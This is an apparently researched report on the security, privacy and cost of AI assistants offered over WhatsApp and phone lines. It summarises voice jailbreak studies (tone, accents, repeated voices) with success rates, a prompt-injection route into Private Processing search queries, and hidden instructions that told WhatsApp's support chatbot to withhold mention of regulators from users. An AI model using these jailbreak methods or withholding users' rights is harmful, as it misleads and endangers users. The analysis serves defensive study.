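| Repeated attempts with different voices | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
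| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks that simply spoke a harmful instruction aloud from 18% to 0.4%, but it barely affected the repeated attack. The written warning was far more effective against the repeated attack, but it led the models to refuse nearly half of the harmless requests, which would make a public assistant close to useless for many callers.

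The filter added only 0.14 seconds. On requests that every model rejected, it cut the average response time from 2.8 seconds to 2.0, because blocked requests often never reached the model. With the written warning, answers and refusals were shorter and so faster. A fast response can therefore be a sign that the assistant is refusing too much.

These figures come from clean synthetic speech and open models, without the extra checks that a commercial service may have. They are better evidence of the trade-off than of how often someone could jailbreak ChatGPT by phone.

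### What a tone of voice can do

Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, tested whether a speaker's tone can make a speech-to-speech model easier to jailbreak. They used a speech program to read the same requests in a neutral voice and in five other styles, such as commanding or friendly, and played the audio to three models.

On OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime, average success rose from 48% with the neutral voice to between 54% and 57%, depending on the style. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, it rose from 61% to between 74% and 77%. On Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was already 87% with the neutral voice and stayed between 85% and 89% across the five styles.

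These tests used wording designed to get past the models' rules. When Yu and colleagues asked blunt harmful questions instead, an urgent tone raised the success rate only from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. Tone seems to help mainly when a jailbreak already has a good chance of working. The study's headline success rate of 98% comes from combining tone with another attack that succeeded 90% of the time on its own.

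Yu and colleagues also tested 20 requests spoken by people. A commanding tone raised the number of successes from 9 to 11 on OpenAI's model and from 12 to 14 on Google's. These differences are too small to prove much. The study was entirely in English, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

Qwen2.5-Omni was easier to jailbreak in writing than in speech, but Yu and colleagues found that the model actually refused in only 13% of the spoken jailbreak attempts that failed. In the others, it broke off early, repeated itself or did both, so the difference was not due to greater caution with speech.

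### Transcribing first

OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends the transcribe-first pipeline for customer support and for tasks that need approval, because the application can generate speech only after it has an approved answer. The provider also gets a written record, which is useful if a caller complains.

Threats are hard to judge from a transcript because it leaves out the speaker's tone. "I'm going to kill him" is usually harmless from someone laughing about a brother who ate the last slice of cake, but the transcript is the same if the speaker means it. A cautious classifier will flag the joke, but making it more lenient may cause it to miss a real threat.

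Transcripts also contain mistakes. Ranjan and colleagues cite word error rates of 8% to 12% in noisy speech, and give the example of "transfer 1000" becoming "transfer 100". If a caller mixes two languages, a transcriber set for one of them may turn the other into similar-sounding words, so the classifier checks a sentence that the caller never said. Background speech, such as a crime drama on television, may also end up in the transcript as if the caller had spoken it.

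Some systems run a speech-to-speech model and produce a transcript alongside it for moderation. The transcript that the classifier checks can then differ from what the model took the caller to say. OpenAI advises developers to treat the transcript of the user's speech as a rough guide rather than an exact record of how the model interpreted the audio.

The transcript of the assistant's speech may also have gaps. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that two or three times in about two weeks of testing, GPT-Realtime-2 said irrelevant things that did not appear in the log. This is a single unconfirmed report, but a check that relies on the transcript could not catch such a failure.

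### Listening directly

A classifier can also work on the sound itself, without waiting for a transcript, which can be produced separately. VoiceSHIELD uses the part of a speech recognizer that converts sound into numbers, averages those numbers over the whole clip and estimates the probability that the request is malicious. This takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range processor.

In Ranjan and colleagues' own test, VoiceSHIELD missed seven of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged one of 647 harmless ones. Four of the missed clips had significant background noise, and the wrongly flagged clip had a non-native accent and two people talking over each other.

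VoiceSHIELD did much worse in the ten-model comparison. Ranjan and colleagues had trained and tested it on studio recordings of actors, in which the harmless examples were requests such as setting a timer. Feng and colleagues took their harmless requests from a set designed for jailbreak tests, so many were probably closer to harmful ones. Their repeated attack also varied language and accent, while VoiceSHIELD works only in English.

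The filter may also be weak because it averages over the whole clip, so a short harmful passage counts for less in a long recording. When Feng and colleagues surrounded a harmful request with harmless material, the filter reduced the attack's success rate only from 16.5% to 15.2%.

A direct classifier can in principle use tone, whispering and other cues that a transcript loses, but it needs examples of them in training. Ranjan and colleagues have not tested theirs on telephone sound. Decisions based on sound are also harder to explain, because a moderator can show a caller the sentence that led to a block but can't easily show them an average of thousands of numbers.

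Developers can combine the two designs. In its advice on moving to GPT-Live, OpenAI asks them to identify the decisions that need the original sound and the checks that must finish before any speech plays. For example, a bank might approve every answer about an account before the assistant speaks it, but let the assistant chat freely about opening hours.

### Languages and accents

Most of the evidence on accents concerns attacks that get through. Feng and colleagues review work by Cheng and others (2025), who found that one family of speech models was easier to jailbreak when the speaker had certain accents. They also cite a 2025 experiment led by Roh, in which requests in synthetic non-native accents got past the models' rules more often than requests in native ones.

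These results suggest that developers have trained the models' refusals mainly on other kinds of speech. They do not show that people with those accents try to break the rules more often. The same gap could lead a filter to block harmless callers with unfamiliar accents, but measurements of that are scarce. Ranjan and colleagues did not record which accents their training data contains, and one false alarm is not enough to show a pattern. OpenAI had testers try GPT-Live in several languages but did not publish results for each.

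A provider could measure whether its filter flags some groups of speakers more often by having people with different accents and languages read the same harmless requests over a phone line, then comparing the flag rates. Real callers would be better evidence than synthetic voices, which may exaggerate accents.

### When most flagged calls are harmless

When abuse is rare, most of the calls a filter flags are harmless. Suppose one call in 10,000 is abusive, and a filter catches 95% of abusive calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 abusive ones and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged calls, or 0.94%, would be abusive.

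If the provider blocked every flagged caller, it would block about 105 harmless people for each abusive one. For even half of the flagged calls to be abusive, the filter would have to wrongly flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless calls.

At the rates in VoiceSHIELD's own tests, with one false alarm in 647 clips and 97.7% of malicious clips caught, the results would be an improvement, but roughly 16 harmless callers would still be flagged for each abusive one. The true false alarm rate could also be several times higher, since one false alarm is too few to establish it.

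Frequent checks also interrupt more harmless calls. A check every 100 characters runs about 45 times in five minutes of assistant speech. If each check wrongly flagged harmless speech once in 1,000 times, and the errors were independent, the checks would interrupt about 4% of harmless calls with that much assistant speech.

Staff could listen to the flagged calls before the provider blocked anyone, but listening to the 10,094 calls in the first example would take about 500 hours at three minutes each, and the calls would have ended by then. Review is more practical for deciding whether to ban someone than for stopping a conversation.

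A better use of a filter on a public line is to have the assistant take small steps automatically, such as declining a question or changing the subject. If it does this by mistake, the caller can rephrase. Ending a call by mistake is worse, but the caller can ring back. Blocking a number lasts longer and may affect someone who never made the call, for example if the number has been recycled.

A provider that waits for several flags before blocking a number should still have a person review the block, because the same harmless caller could be flagged repeatedly. Someone with an unfamiliar accent, or with a television always on in the background, could set off the filter on every call. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 1% of calls, a harmless caller would have only a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged on three calls in a row.

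### Voice agents that make scam calls

A criminal can also use a voice agent to call victims. The harm then comes from the assistant's own speech, and each sentence may sound like ordinary customer service. There is little measured evidence on this. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, argues that lifelike voices help scammers because people used to be able to tell from a robotic voice that nobody was there. His example is Dessa, a speech model from the payments company Block that laughs and murmurs along, but he gives no figures, and Block has released only a research preview with hand-picked demonstrations. Ranjan and colleagues write that voice agents already start many common scams, also without figures. OpenAI included scams and manipulation in its testing of GPT-Live but published no success rate for them. At OpenAI's price of five cents a minute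 for GPT-Live-1, the voice for 1,000 five-minute calls would cost $250, plus the cost of the phone charges and the model that does the reasoning.

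## Who can read or hear what people tell these assistants?

OpenAI receives the questions people ask ChatGPT on WhatsApp or by phone, because ChatGPT has to process them to answer. Meta also receives ordinary conversations with Meta AI. For some of its AI features, Meta has built a more private system that runs the model on isolated hardware, which Meta says its own staff cannot look into.

### What end-to-end encryption covers

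With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. WhatsApp protects personal chats this way and promises in its *Key Updates* that it "can't read or listen to" them. The messages stay on users' phones, apart from encrypted backups, according to *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a review that Meta commissioned from the security company NCC Group.

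Encryption protects a message only until it arrives. After that, a friend can show it to someone else, and a company can store it, let its staff read it or be ordered to give it to a court. Businesses also normally connect to WhatsApp through servers that Meta runs for them, so Meta's computers handle a WhatsApp message to ChatGPT before OpenAI receives it.

Messages to Meta AI are not end-to-end encrypted, the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond explained in *AI van WhatsApp kijkt mee* (2025). Meta stores what people ask, can read it and may use it to improve the assistant. If someone types @MetaAI in a group, Meta receives that question, but the messages between members stay encrypted. Duong (2026) found in *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* that a March 2026 change to WhatsApp's privacy policy for Ireland added troubleshooting logs and usage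 information to the data the chatbot sends to Meta.

An ordinary phone call has no end-to-end encryption either. The phone companies that carry it can listen, for example under a court order, though they normally keep only a record of who called whom, when and for how long. The same is true of a call to 1-800-ChatGPT, and OpenAI also keeps its own copy.

| | Who can read or hear it | Who keeps it, and for how long |
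|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp chat between two people | The two people | Their phones, until they delete it, and any backups |
| ChatGPT on WhatsApp | The user and OpenAI, with Meta's servers in between | The user's phone and OpenAI, for a period OpenAI does not give on its help page |
| Ordinary chat with Meta AI | The user, Meta and anyone else in the chat | The user's phone and Meta's servers |
| Meta AI through Private Processing | The user, according to Meta | Nobody except the user once the session ends, according to Meta |
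| Phone call between two people | The two people and the phone companies | Normally nobody, apart from the record that the call took place |
| Call to 1-800-ChatGPT | The caller, the phone companies and OpenAI | OpenAI, for "a limited period" |

WhatsApp users can keep AI out of a chat with a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy, which also prevents members from exporting the chat, according to The Citizen's *That viral WhatsApp warning is wrong*. Consumentenbond found the setting cumbersome because people have to turn it on for each chat, the other person can turn it off, and in a group only the administrator can change it. Users also cannot remove the Meta AI button, although Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that using the assistant would be optional.

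### What OpenAI does with calls

When OpenAI's phone line opened in December 2024, the greeting included the sentence "Our conversation may be reviewed for safety." Brice (2024), in *OpenAI says it's not using voice data or transcripts of calls*, also reported that a spokesperson said OpenAI was not training its models on calls, transcripts or WhatsApp messages sent to the service, and had no plans to start training on calls.

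Some observers had expected OpenAI to use the line to collect speech. Google had done this with GOOG-411, a free directory line launched in 2007, and callers' voices helped it improve speech recognition. Recordings of natural conversation are scarce, and a public phone line picks up many accents and kinds of background noise.

As of early September 2026, OpenAI's help page still allowed the company to store and review calls and transcripts for safety and to prevent abuse, but it did not mention training. The omission matters because OpenAI does allow itself to train on calls to its product support line. Callers who want to know whether it trains on their calls today have only its 2024 statement to the press. That statement described the company's choice at the time and did not bind it, since the privacy policy in force at the launch let OpenAI train on what users provide.

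On that page, OpenAI describes storage and review only for calls. It does not say how long it keeps WhatsApp messages or whether staff may read them.

### How Private Processing works

Meta's more private system, Private Processing, handles tasks such as summarizing unread messages and suggesting replies. In May 2026 Meta announced that it would also use the system for Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to Meta AI, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026).

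The system relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. The processor encrypts the memory with keys that the machine's operator cannot obtain. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes what happens when a user asks for a summary:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without showing whose.
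2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly removes the phone's internet address, so Meta cannot send a chosen person's request to a machine it has tampered with.
3. The isolated machine sends the phone a report signed by its AMD processor. The report contains a fingerprint of the software the machine is running, along with a random number the phone has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report.
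4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD and that the fingerprint appears in a public log kept by another infrastructure company, Cloudflare. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone and the machine agree on a key that Meta does not have, and the phone sends the messages.

The machine keeps nothing after it replies, so if the user asks a follow-up question, the phone has to send the earlier conversation again. With ChatGPT or ordinary Meta AI, the provider stores that conversation.

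Callers on an ordinary phone line cannot get this protection because an old handset has no software to check the report. Meta says the same method can protect live audio within its app.

### What outside reviewers found

Meta hired two security companies to examine the summary feature in 2025, before it launched. One of them, Trail of Bits, found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or that the system retained it afterwards (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*). The review also found 28 problems, eight of them high severity. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight it left unresolved were all rated low severity or informational.

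Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 115 person-days on their review and reported 21 problems. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and postponed one.

Several of the problems would have undermined the central promise. The phone did not require a fresh report, so an attacker who had stolen a key from one machine could have reused that machine's old report to pose as an isolated machine. The software that controls the host computer could have attached an extra network connection to the isolated part, and messages could have leaked through it. Meta also supplied the keys that phones used to hide their identity, so it could have given one person a unique key and recognized that person's requests. Meta fixed all three problems, and Fastly now distributes the identity-hiding keys.

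Two high-severity problems from the Trail of Bits review were only partly fixed. First, an attacker who physically extracted the secret key from an AMD processor could use it to pose as one of Meta's machines. Meta now publishes a list of its processors, but outsiders cannot check that each one is intact and in Meta's data centers. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the software from its source code to confirm that it matched what was running.

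Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a summary published in April, stated that Meta had patched the flaws that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. Either Meta had finished the two partial fixes by then, or Trail of Bits did not count the problems they addressed among those flaws. The summary concluded more broadly that isolated hardware is no "silver bullet", because any input the system fails to measure or check can give attackers a way in.

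The reviews are good evidence that Meta built what it described, but users still have to trust several companies. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that Meta must not hide malicious behavior in software that outsiders cannot inspect, lose control of its signing keys, or collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. They also note that the AMD and NVIDIA hardware protections are recent and have had flaws. Both reviews examined message summaries and preceded Incognito Chat, so they are weaker evidence about a system that now holds long conversations and searches the web.

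### What Private Processing does not protect

If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query that leaves the isolated hardware and goes in readable form to Meta, which forwards it to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity to queries, limits each one to 100 characters and allows at most five per request. Users can see the queries or turn searching off.

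Still, a 500-character query has room for a name, an address and a diagnosis, so it can identify someone even without their account attached. Meta argues that prompt injection cannot expose messages to outsiders because features built on the system share data with nobody else, but searching is a partial exception. A planted instruction in a message might lead the model to put private details in a query. Those details would go to Meta and the search company, not directly to the attacker, so this attack is much weaker than the ones that sent data to an attacker's website.

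For some features, the phone connects directly to Meta after a machine has been chosen, so Meta may see the phone's internet address. Meta would learn that someone was using the feature but not what they wrote. When a model needs several NVIDIA processors, the links between them are unencrypted on current hardware. Meta considers interception difficult because the links are very fast and no suitable equipment is sold commercially. Its threat model excludes attacks that need help from its hardware suppliers.

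Meta also keeps the models and their standing instructions private. The public log contains fingerprints of them, so outsiders could tell that an instruction had changed but could not read it.

Users can have WhatsApp report what the phone sent, what came back and which software handled it. Reporting is off by default, and the reports stay on the phone. A researcher can use them to check one phone's traffic, but few other people are likely to turn reporting on.

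### Conversations that became public

The best-known exposures of assistant conversations came from sharing features. In July 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in search results because users had created public links and ticked a box that made the conversations discoverable. OpenAI soon removed the box. The following month, hundreds of thousands of conversations with Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, appeared in search results because its share button published each one as a page that search engines could read. Many of these users probably thought that only the person they sent the link to would see the conversation.

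Encryption would not have prevented this, because the users had asked the service to publish a copy. A provider could have made shared links expire and told search engines to ignore them. Neither case involved a messaging app or phone line, where people more often share an answer by forwarding it. But some services create extra copies of conversations. Both Kakao and OpenAI keep records of a ChatGPT conversation in KakaoTalk, so a leak at either company could expose it.

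Conversations can also leak through tracking software. PPC Land reported that a lawsuit filed on 31 March 2026 accused the AI company Perplexity of passing private conversations to Meta through advertising trackers. The plaintiffs withdrew the suit on 1 May, so no court decided whether the claim was true.

### Hidden instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026, the data-deletion company Redact revealed what Meta had told WhatsApp's support chatbot to leave out of its answers. Redact found notes for the chatbot in the code of the public help pages, where visitors would not see them. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) reports that Redact read 545 pages and counted 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of them.

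One block concerned people who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. WhatsApp allows deletion only from the app on the user's main phone. The chatbot was not to recommend that these people contact a data protection authority or any other regulator. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe states that users have the right to complain to such an authority, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, guarantees that right. Under another block, once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, the chatbot was not to cite privacy laws, even if the user brought them up.

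Most of the notes were routine, The Hacker News reports, and some were meant to protect users, such as one against advising anyone to lie about their age. TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste* points out that WhatsApp may have a security reason for refusing to delete accounts by hand. It often cannot verify who is asking, so a criminal could have a stranger's account deleted. This reason does not explain why the chatbot should avoid mentioning a regulator, since the regulator would check the complaint itself.

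WhatsApp spokesman Joshua Breckman said the notes were meant for the chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a technical error. He said WhatsApp wanted its support chatbots to give advice about the app, not legal advice, and that the company informs users about their data rights. According to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), he did not say how long the notes had been public or whether other companies' chatbots had read them. Meta had removed the notes by 18 October.

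Wired journalists confirmed the notes in archived copies of the pages from 9 October, according to РБК-Украина's *Скандальный слив кода*. Redact did not test the chatbot, so nobody outside Meta knows whether it followed the notes. A support chatbot can reasonably refuse to interpret the law, since it could easily get it wrong. But telling someone that a regulator exists is not legal advice, and a person locked out of an account may have no other obvious place to ask.

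Outsiders learned of these instructions only by accident. If Meta gave similar instructions to a model in Private Processing, researchers could see a fingerprint in the log but not their text.

### Privacy and abuse detection

OpenAI says it stores calls for safety and abuse prevention. Staff can use stored calls to check a complaint that the assistant gave dangerous advice, find out how a new jailbreak works, or correct a mistaken block. A provider that keeps no records, or cannot read them, has to depend on users to report problems, and a user who has just jailbroken the assistant has no reason to report it.

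However, people ask assistants about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and a provider cannot leak, sell or hand over conversations it never held. Also, when abuse is rare, nearly all the flagged calls that staff listen to are from people who have done nothing wrong.

Meta's design eases the conflict by checking conversations inside the isolated hardware. In the version Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed, a second model checked whether each summary met Meta's standards before the user saw it. Meta says it also hides how much data passes between the machines, because the amount could let an observer guess the result of the check.

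A check of this kind can withhold an answer, but it cannot alert anyone or lead to a ban. Repeated attempts make a jailbreak much more likely to work. A provider with records could notice them, but in a private mode the attacker could start a new conversation for each attempt, and the model would have no access to the others. Anonymous credentials help a little because each one works only a limited number of times, so Meta can restrict how fast people use the system without knowing who they are.

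A provider could let the isolated system release only the most serious cases, such as a threat to someone's life, for staff to review. Because such cases are rare, many of the released conversations would be harmless, and Meta could no longer promise that it cannot read users' conversations. Users would also have to trust Meta not to widen the criteria, and outsiders could not check this while the models and instructions stay private.

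Reports from users avoid that problem because the user decides what to share. They work well when the assistant has harmed the user, for example with bad medical advice, but not when the user is causing the harm.

A provider could also keep records of an assistant's actions but not of its conversations. If an assistant sent 200 messages in an hour, the provider could suspect from the count alone that someone had hijacked it, and stop it without reading the messages. These records would not catch a user who only wants harmful information. For that, the provider would have to rely on the model's refusals and the checks inside the isolated hardware.

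## What does offering the service free do to its security?

Because the provider pays for every message and minute of calls while users pay nothing, an attacker can run up the provider's bill or get a large amount of free work from a model. The provider also has to fund the service some other way, increasingly through advertising, which gives it a new use for people's conversations and gives scammers a new way to reach them. It is harder to establish whether free users also get weaker safeguards than paying ones.

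### What a message or a minute costs

Providers do not publish what a conversation costs them, but OpenAI publishes what it charges other developers for its models. Those prices are an imperfect guide to its costs, because they probably include a profit and OpenAI may run its free services on models it does not sell.

OpenAI charges for text by the *token*, which averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose the model reads 1,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and writes a 300-token answer. The table shows what $1 would buy at the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* in late November 2026.

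| Model | Price | What $1 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (text) | $0.10 per million tokens read, $0.50 per million written | 4,000 exchanges |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (text) | $2 read, $10 written | 200 exchanges |
| GPT-6 Astra (text) | $10 read, $50 written | 40 exchanges |
| GPT-Live-1 (voice) | $0.05 a minute | 20 minutes |

A minute of voice costs as much as 200 exchanges with Luna. The voice price doesn't include the model that does the reasoning, and each web search adds a cent. OpenAI charges for its other voice models by the audio token. *OpenAI Realtime API pricing*, by the voice software company Fora Soft, puts a minute of the assistant's speech at 7.7 cents on the full-sized model and 2.4 cents on the small one.

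### Who pays instead

Most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it. In January 2026, Sims's *ChatGPT is getting ads soon, starting with free users* put the free tier at roughly 95% of weekly users. The December figures of 1.2 billion users and more than 100 million paying customers imply a free share of a little over 90%.

Subscribers and business customers cover part of the cost of serving free users, and investors have covered much of the rest. AI expert Henry Adjer told the BBC in January that OpenAI "continues to burn investor money" (PC Gamer's *Here we go*). Benji Shomair, who runs OpenAI's efforts to make money from ChatGPT, argues that the company's mission requires an ad business because far more people need to use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it (AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*).

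At the end of August, ads were earning OpenAI money at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). With more than a billion weekly users, that is less than $1 per person per year, or about 8 cents a month. At developer prices, 8 cents buys more than 300 exchanges with Luna but less than two minutes of voice. Ad revenue per user varies widely, because OpenAI shows ads only to some users in some countries. Still, ads could plausibly pay for short text conversations, but they fall far short of covering someone who talks on the phone for 30 minutes a month.

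Meta pays for Meta AI out of its other business, mostly advertising on Facebook and Instagram. A provider that reaches people through someone else's app lacks that income and may also owe the app's owner a fee.

### Usage limits as a security control

Providers limit free use mainly to control their costs, but the limits also restrict attackers. The phone line's 30 free minutes a month would cost $1.50 at the GPT-Live-1 price. A jailbreaker who kept repeating a harmful request in different voices would use up those minutes in 20 attempts if each took a minute and a half. Enforcing the limit doesn't require judging what the caller said, so the limit works even where the provider cannot read the conversation.

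Even with a limit of 50 messages a day, an assistant could be expensive to run if it has no maximum message length, since a single 10,000-token answer from Astra costs 50 cents.

Per-user limits fail when an attacker can easily pose as a new user. Someone who wants free voice from OpenAI's model will get a second number only if the money and effort involved are worth less than $1.50, because otherwise they could buy the same usage at the developer price. The phone line is therefore a poor source of free AI for a business. The small saving does not deter people who want to avoid opening a developer account in their own name, or who want to make OpenAI spend money.

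Forging caller ID makes it easy to take on new identities on the phone line, though not on WhatsApp. A forger could get a new allowance of free minutes with every call, and the number's real owner may find their minutes used up before they ever call.

Suppose an attacker can call from 10,000 numbers and uses the full 30 minutes allowed on each every month. At $0.05 a minute, those 300,000 minutes would cost the operator $15,000 a month, plus the phone charges and the model behind the voice. The attacker would need only about seven calls running at a time, day and night, because a 30-day month has 43,200 minutes. No number would exceed its limit, and seven calls would be easy to miss on a busy line.

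To notice calls from forged numbers, the provider would have to compare calls across numbers and look for patterns, such as many calls that last exactly 30 minutes or play the same recording. It could also cap spending on the whole line, but then an attacker could use up the budget and shut everyone else out. A smaller allowance for calls without an A-grade signature would make forgery less useful, but it would also penalize the many honest callers whose phone companies do not provide one.

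South Korea's planned free service would have no usage limit at all, so its operators will need some other way to recognize automated use.

### Fraud on toll-free lines

The FCC explains that the owner of a toll-free number, rather than the caller, pays for calls to it. OpenAI therefore pays for calls to 1-800-ChatGPT as well as for running the model that answers them. It does not disclose the rate.

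When a business pays for the calls it receives, part of the payment has traditionally gone to the phone company where the call began. Criminals have profited from this through *traffic pumping*, in which that phone company shares the money with whoever generates the calls. According to Commsrisk, the money is paid even if nobody answers.

According to *FCC's Novel TCPA Enforcement Action Targets Arbitrage Schemes*, published by the law firm Wiley, a group called Dorsher allegedly made 9,763,599 recorded calls to businesses' toll-free numbers between 1 January and 2 March 2021, about 160,000 a day. The FCC said Dorsher received its share of the proceeds as credits and used them to fund floods of calls that tied up other organizations' phone lines. The FCC proposed a fine of $116 million in the case, its first of this kind against a robocaller.

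The FCC had already ordered phone companies in October 2020 to gradually stop collecting most toll-free charges from one another and recover their costs from their own subscribers, Bloomberg reported. This removes the payment that robocallers shared. Somos, which administers toll-free numbers in the United States, says the problem is getting better, and also credits faster tracing of illegal calls and the FCC's decision to let phone companies cut off others that send them many robocalls. Tracing remains difficult, according to Somos, because almost all of these schemes use forged caller ID and pass calls through several phone companies.

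An assistant is a better target than an ordinary business in that it may keep replying to a recording until the free minutes run out, while an employee would hang up. There appears to be no public report of traffic pumping against 1-800-ChatGPT, and criminals now have less to gain from it. However, someone who only wanted to cost OpenAI money would not need a share of the fees.

### Ads in ChatGPT

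OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. They appear below the answer for people on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription, and people who aren't logged in may see them too. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad system, and it covered 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries and puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

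A separate model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, reads the conversation, summarizes it and looks for suitable ads, according to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. Other software filters and scores the candidates, and the best ones enter an auction. If someone asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand, the orchestrator may search for hiking shoes. If it finds nothing suitable, ChatGPT shows no ad.

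The conversation stays inside OpenAI, but a second model now processes it for a commercial purpose. The system also uses the person's general location and language. If personalized ads are on, it can draw on past chats, memories and reactions to earlier ads. OpenAI does not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

OpenAI says advertisers get only totals, such as views and clicks. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* reports that an OpenAI executive told advertisers not to expect to see the prompts behind their ads. But if a company advertises help for people behind on their rent, someone who clicks the ad may well have asked ChatGPT about a similar problem. The company can only guess, because OpenAI does not let advertisers choose exactly which conversations their ads appear in.

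An advertiser learns more if the user talks to its chatbot, because the advertiser sees whatever the user writes. Businesses can offer their own chatbots inside ChatGPT and pay to promote them, and in November OpenAI extended this beyond the United States, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*.

The Keyword reports that OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April 2026 lets the company receive purchase data from advertisers to measure whether ads work. The policy also covers sharing users' cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners to target ads on other companies' sites.

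OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it never sells user data to advertisers and that it will always offer a way to avoid ads. Users on the Free plan who avoid ads get fewer messages and features. OpenAI also says it does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as personal health and politics. It uses machine-learning models to enforce these rules because ChatGPT receives millions of requests a minute. The models must, for example, distinguish someone discussing their own depression from someone studying the illness, and at that volume even a low error rate will produce many mistakes.

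Some of OpenAI's commitments have changed since the launch. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the ad rules between March and August. In November, OpenAI removed a statement from its shopping documentation that partnerships did not influence product results, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For*. OpenAI still says there that product results are not ads. The change leaves room for partnerships to influence the results, but is not evidence that they do.

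*Ads in ChatGPT* does not mention WhatsApp or the phone line. Ads on a call would raise two extra problems. A caller would hear the ad and the answer one after the other, with no screen to separate them, and OpenAI would have no account to use in estimating the caller's age.

### Meta AI and ad targeting

Meta uses what people say to Meta AI to choose the ads they see on its other services. This policy took effect on 16 December 2025, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). Proton sells private email and other privacy products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Génération-NT's *Meta utilise vos conversations IA pour vous cibler avec de la publicité* reports that the policy also covers Meta's image generator and smart glasses, and that it exempts the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The article advises people elsewhere not to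 link their WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram accounts, so that Meta has less data to combine.

When Meta announced the change, it said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to select ads. However, The News International's *Meta AI ads policy raises privacy concerns across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* (2026) says users can expect, for example, health ads after asking a health question. It cites no test, so the example may be wrong. It also reports that more than 36 consumer groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that users could not make an informed choice. Meta replied that it had notified users in October 2025.

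Conversations in Incognito Chat should stay out of this system, if Private Processing works as Meta describes. Meta therefore has a commercial reason not to make its most private mode the default.

### Misleading and malicious ads

The clearest published case of a harmful ad inside an assistant is from 2023. Researchers at the security company Malwarebytes asked Microsoft's Bing Chat for a network tool, and it gave them a link to an imitation site whose address differed from the real one by one letter (TechRadar's *Bing AI chat messages are being hijacked by ads pushing malware*). The site offered an installer meant to fetch malware, though the last stage of the attack no longer worked. Bing Chat showed some of the same ads as Bing's search engine, so a scam ad in one could appear in the other.

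In 2026, criminals bought Google ads aimed at people searching for ChatGPT. Some of the ads led to Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users create and OpenAI hosts on its real website, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Fake ChatGPT scam uses trusted websites to trick users into installing malware*. The fake assistant claimed that the normal service had limited availability and sent people to a "backup" site, which tried to get them to install malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. People who often hit free-tier limits may have found that story believable.

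The security company Island counted about 850 visits through these ads over three months, but the data does not show how many people the malware affected, according to Cybernews' *850+ fake ChatGPT ads on Google trick Windows users into installing malware*. Another company, Huntress, investigated at least 40 related incidents and traced two infections to a Custom GPT. By 25 September, OpenAI had removed the Custom GPT that Huntress reported, and two days later researchers found another. OpenAI planned to retire Custom GPTs by December, according to Digital Trends' *A fake ChatGPT model on the official website is tricking users*.

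Those ads ran on Google. Apparently no one has yet published a case of an ad inside ChatGPT delivering malware. But the number of advertisers grew fivefold in about two months, and if one in 1,000 were dishonest, 100 would be.

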